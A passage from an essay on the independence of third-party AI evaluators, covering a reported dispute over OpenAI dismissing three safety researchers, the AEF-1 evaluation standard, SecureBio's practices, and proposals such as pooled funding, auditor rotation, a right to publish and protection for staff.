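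OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not describe the conduct publicly or link the dismissals to METR.

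The researchers gave different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests. In their joint letter, the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

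Later reporting added a possible reason for the dismissals. According to EconoTimes, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 22 October that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered the app unapproved but said that its use was not the only reason.

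Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without knowing what information the three shared and what the rules allowed. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, but it may also enforce its confidentiality rules selectively against critics. The dismissals cannot have affected METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which came out in late August. They could affect later audits, since the three said current employees had become afraid to speak.

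They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI has since said it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. The terms of those contracts will be better evidence of its intentions than either side's statements.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information.

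SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, describes how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters and reports when its access was insufficient. It sometimes accepts money from companies to cover its costs, but never on the condition that it reports a particular result. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but cannot remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1, for example by keeping some tests secret so that developers cannot prepare for them.

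AEF-1's rules address several forms of capture. An evaluator that controls its own analysis and must disclose its funding is harder to influence without anyone noticing. But the standard applies once an evaluation has begun, and a developer that dislikes a report can choose another evaluator next time. Evaluators also wrote the standard for themselves, so outsiders need some way to check that they follow it.

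AEF-1 may also suit well-equipped evaluators best. Eight of the twelve African projects had an African evaluator and tested models, but none of the eight documented that it met all of AEF-1's conditions for its African participants. Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. A regulator that accepted only evaluations meeting the standard could therefore exclude the people who best know a language or a local risk, unless it also helped them get access.

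### Pooled funding and rotation

With a pooled fund, an evaluator's income would not depend on one company's goodwill. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, which their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. This resembles the central pool in Gujarat, but there the factories could not choose their auditors. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". If the companies still decided when to invite an assessor and which one, a common fund would solve only part of the problem.

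Rotation limits how long an auditor can profit from pleasing one client. In the last year of a fixed term, the auditor has no renewal to lose. Rotation works less well when only a few evaluators can test frontier models and only a few companies make them, because an evaluator that leaves one developer will soon want work from another, or from the same one again. It works better if someone other than the developer picks the next auditor, since otherwise each required change gives the developer a chance to find a more lenient one.

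### A right to publish and protection for staff

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's ISED, recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default. A right to publish would need exceptions for information such as instructions for making a weapon, personal data and genuine trade secrets. The developer could request redactions on these grounds, and an independent party could settle disputes. The evaluator should always be free to state whether a redaction affects its conclusions, as METR did after its work at Anthropic.

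The right to publish does little for an evaluator that expects to lose access for using it. A contract that guarantees access for several years, whatever the first report concludes, would make it safer to publish a critical one. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where speakers called for legal protection for outside evaluators. Such a safe harbour could discourage lawsuits like X's, but a company's promise not to sue would not prevent a government from refusing an evaluator a visa.

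Employees also need protection, and clearer rules would help both them and the company. Before an audit begins, the company and the auditor could agree in writing which employees may speak to the auditor, what they may share and through which channels, with the auditor keeping a copy. If the company later dismissed one of those employees for talking to the auditor, an independent reviewer could compare the employee's conduct with the agreement. Such an agreement might have settled the dispute over how Korbak communicated with METR, but not the one over Wang's access to an executive's email.
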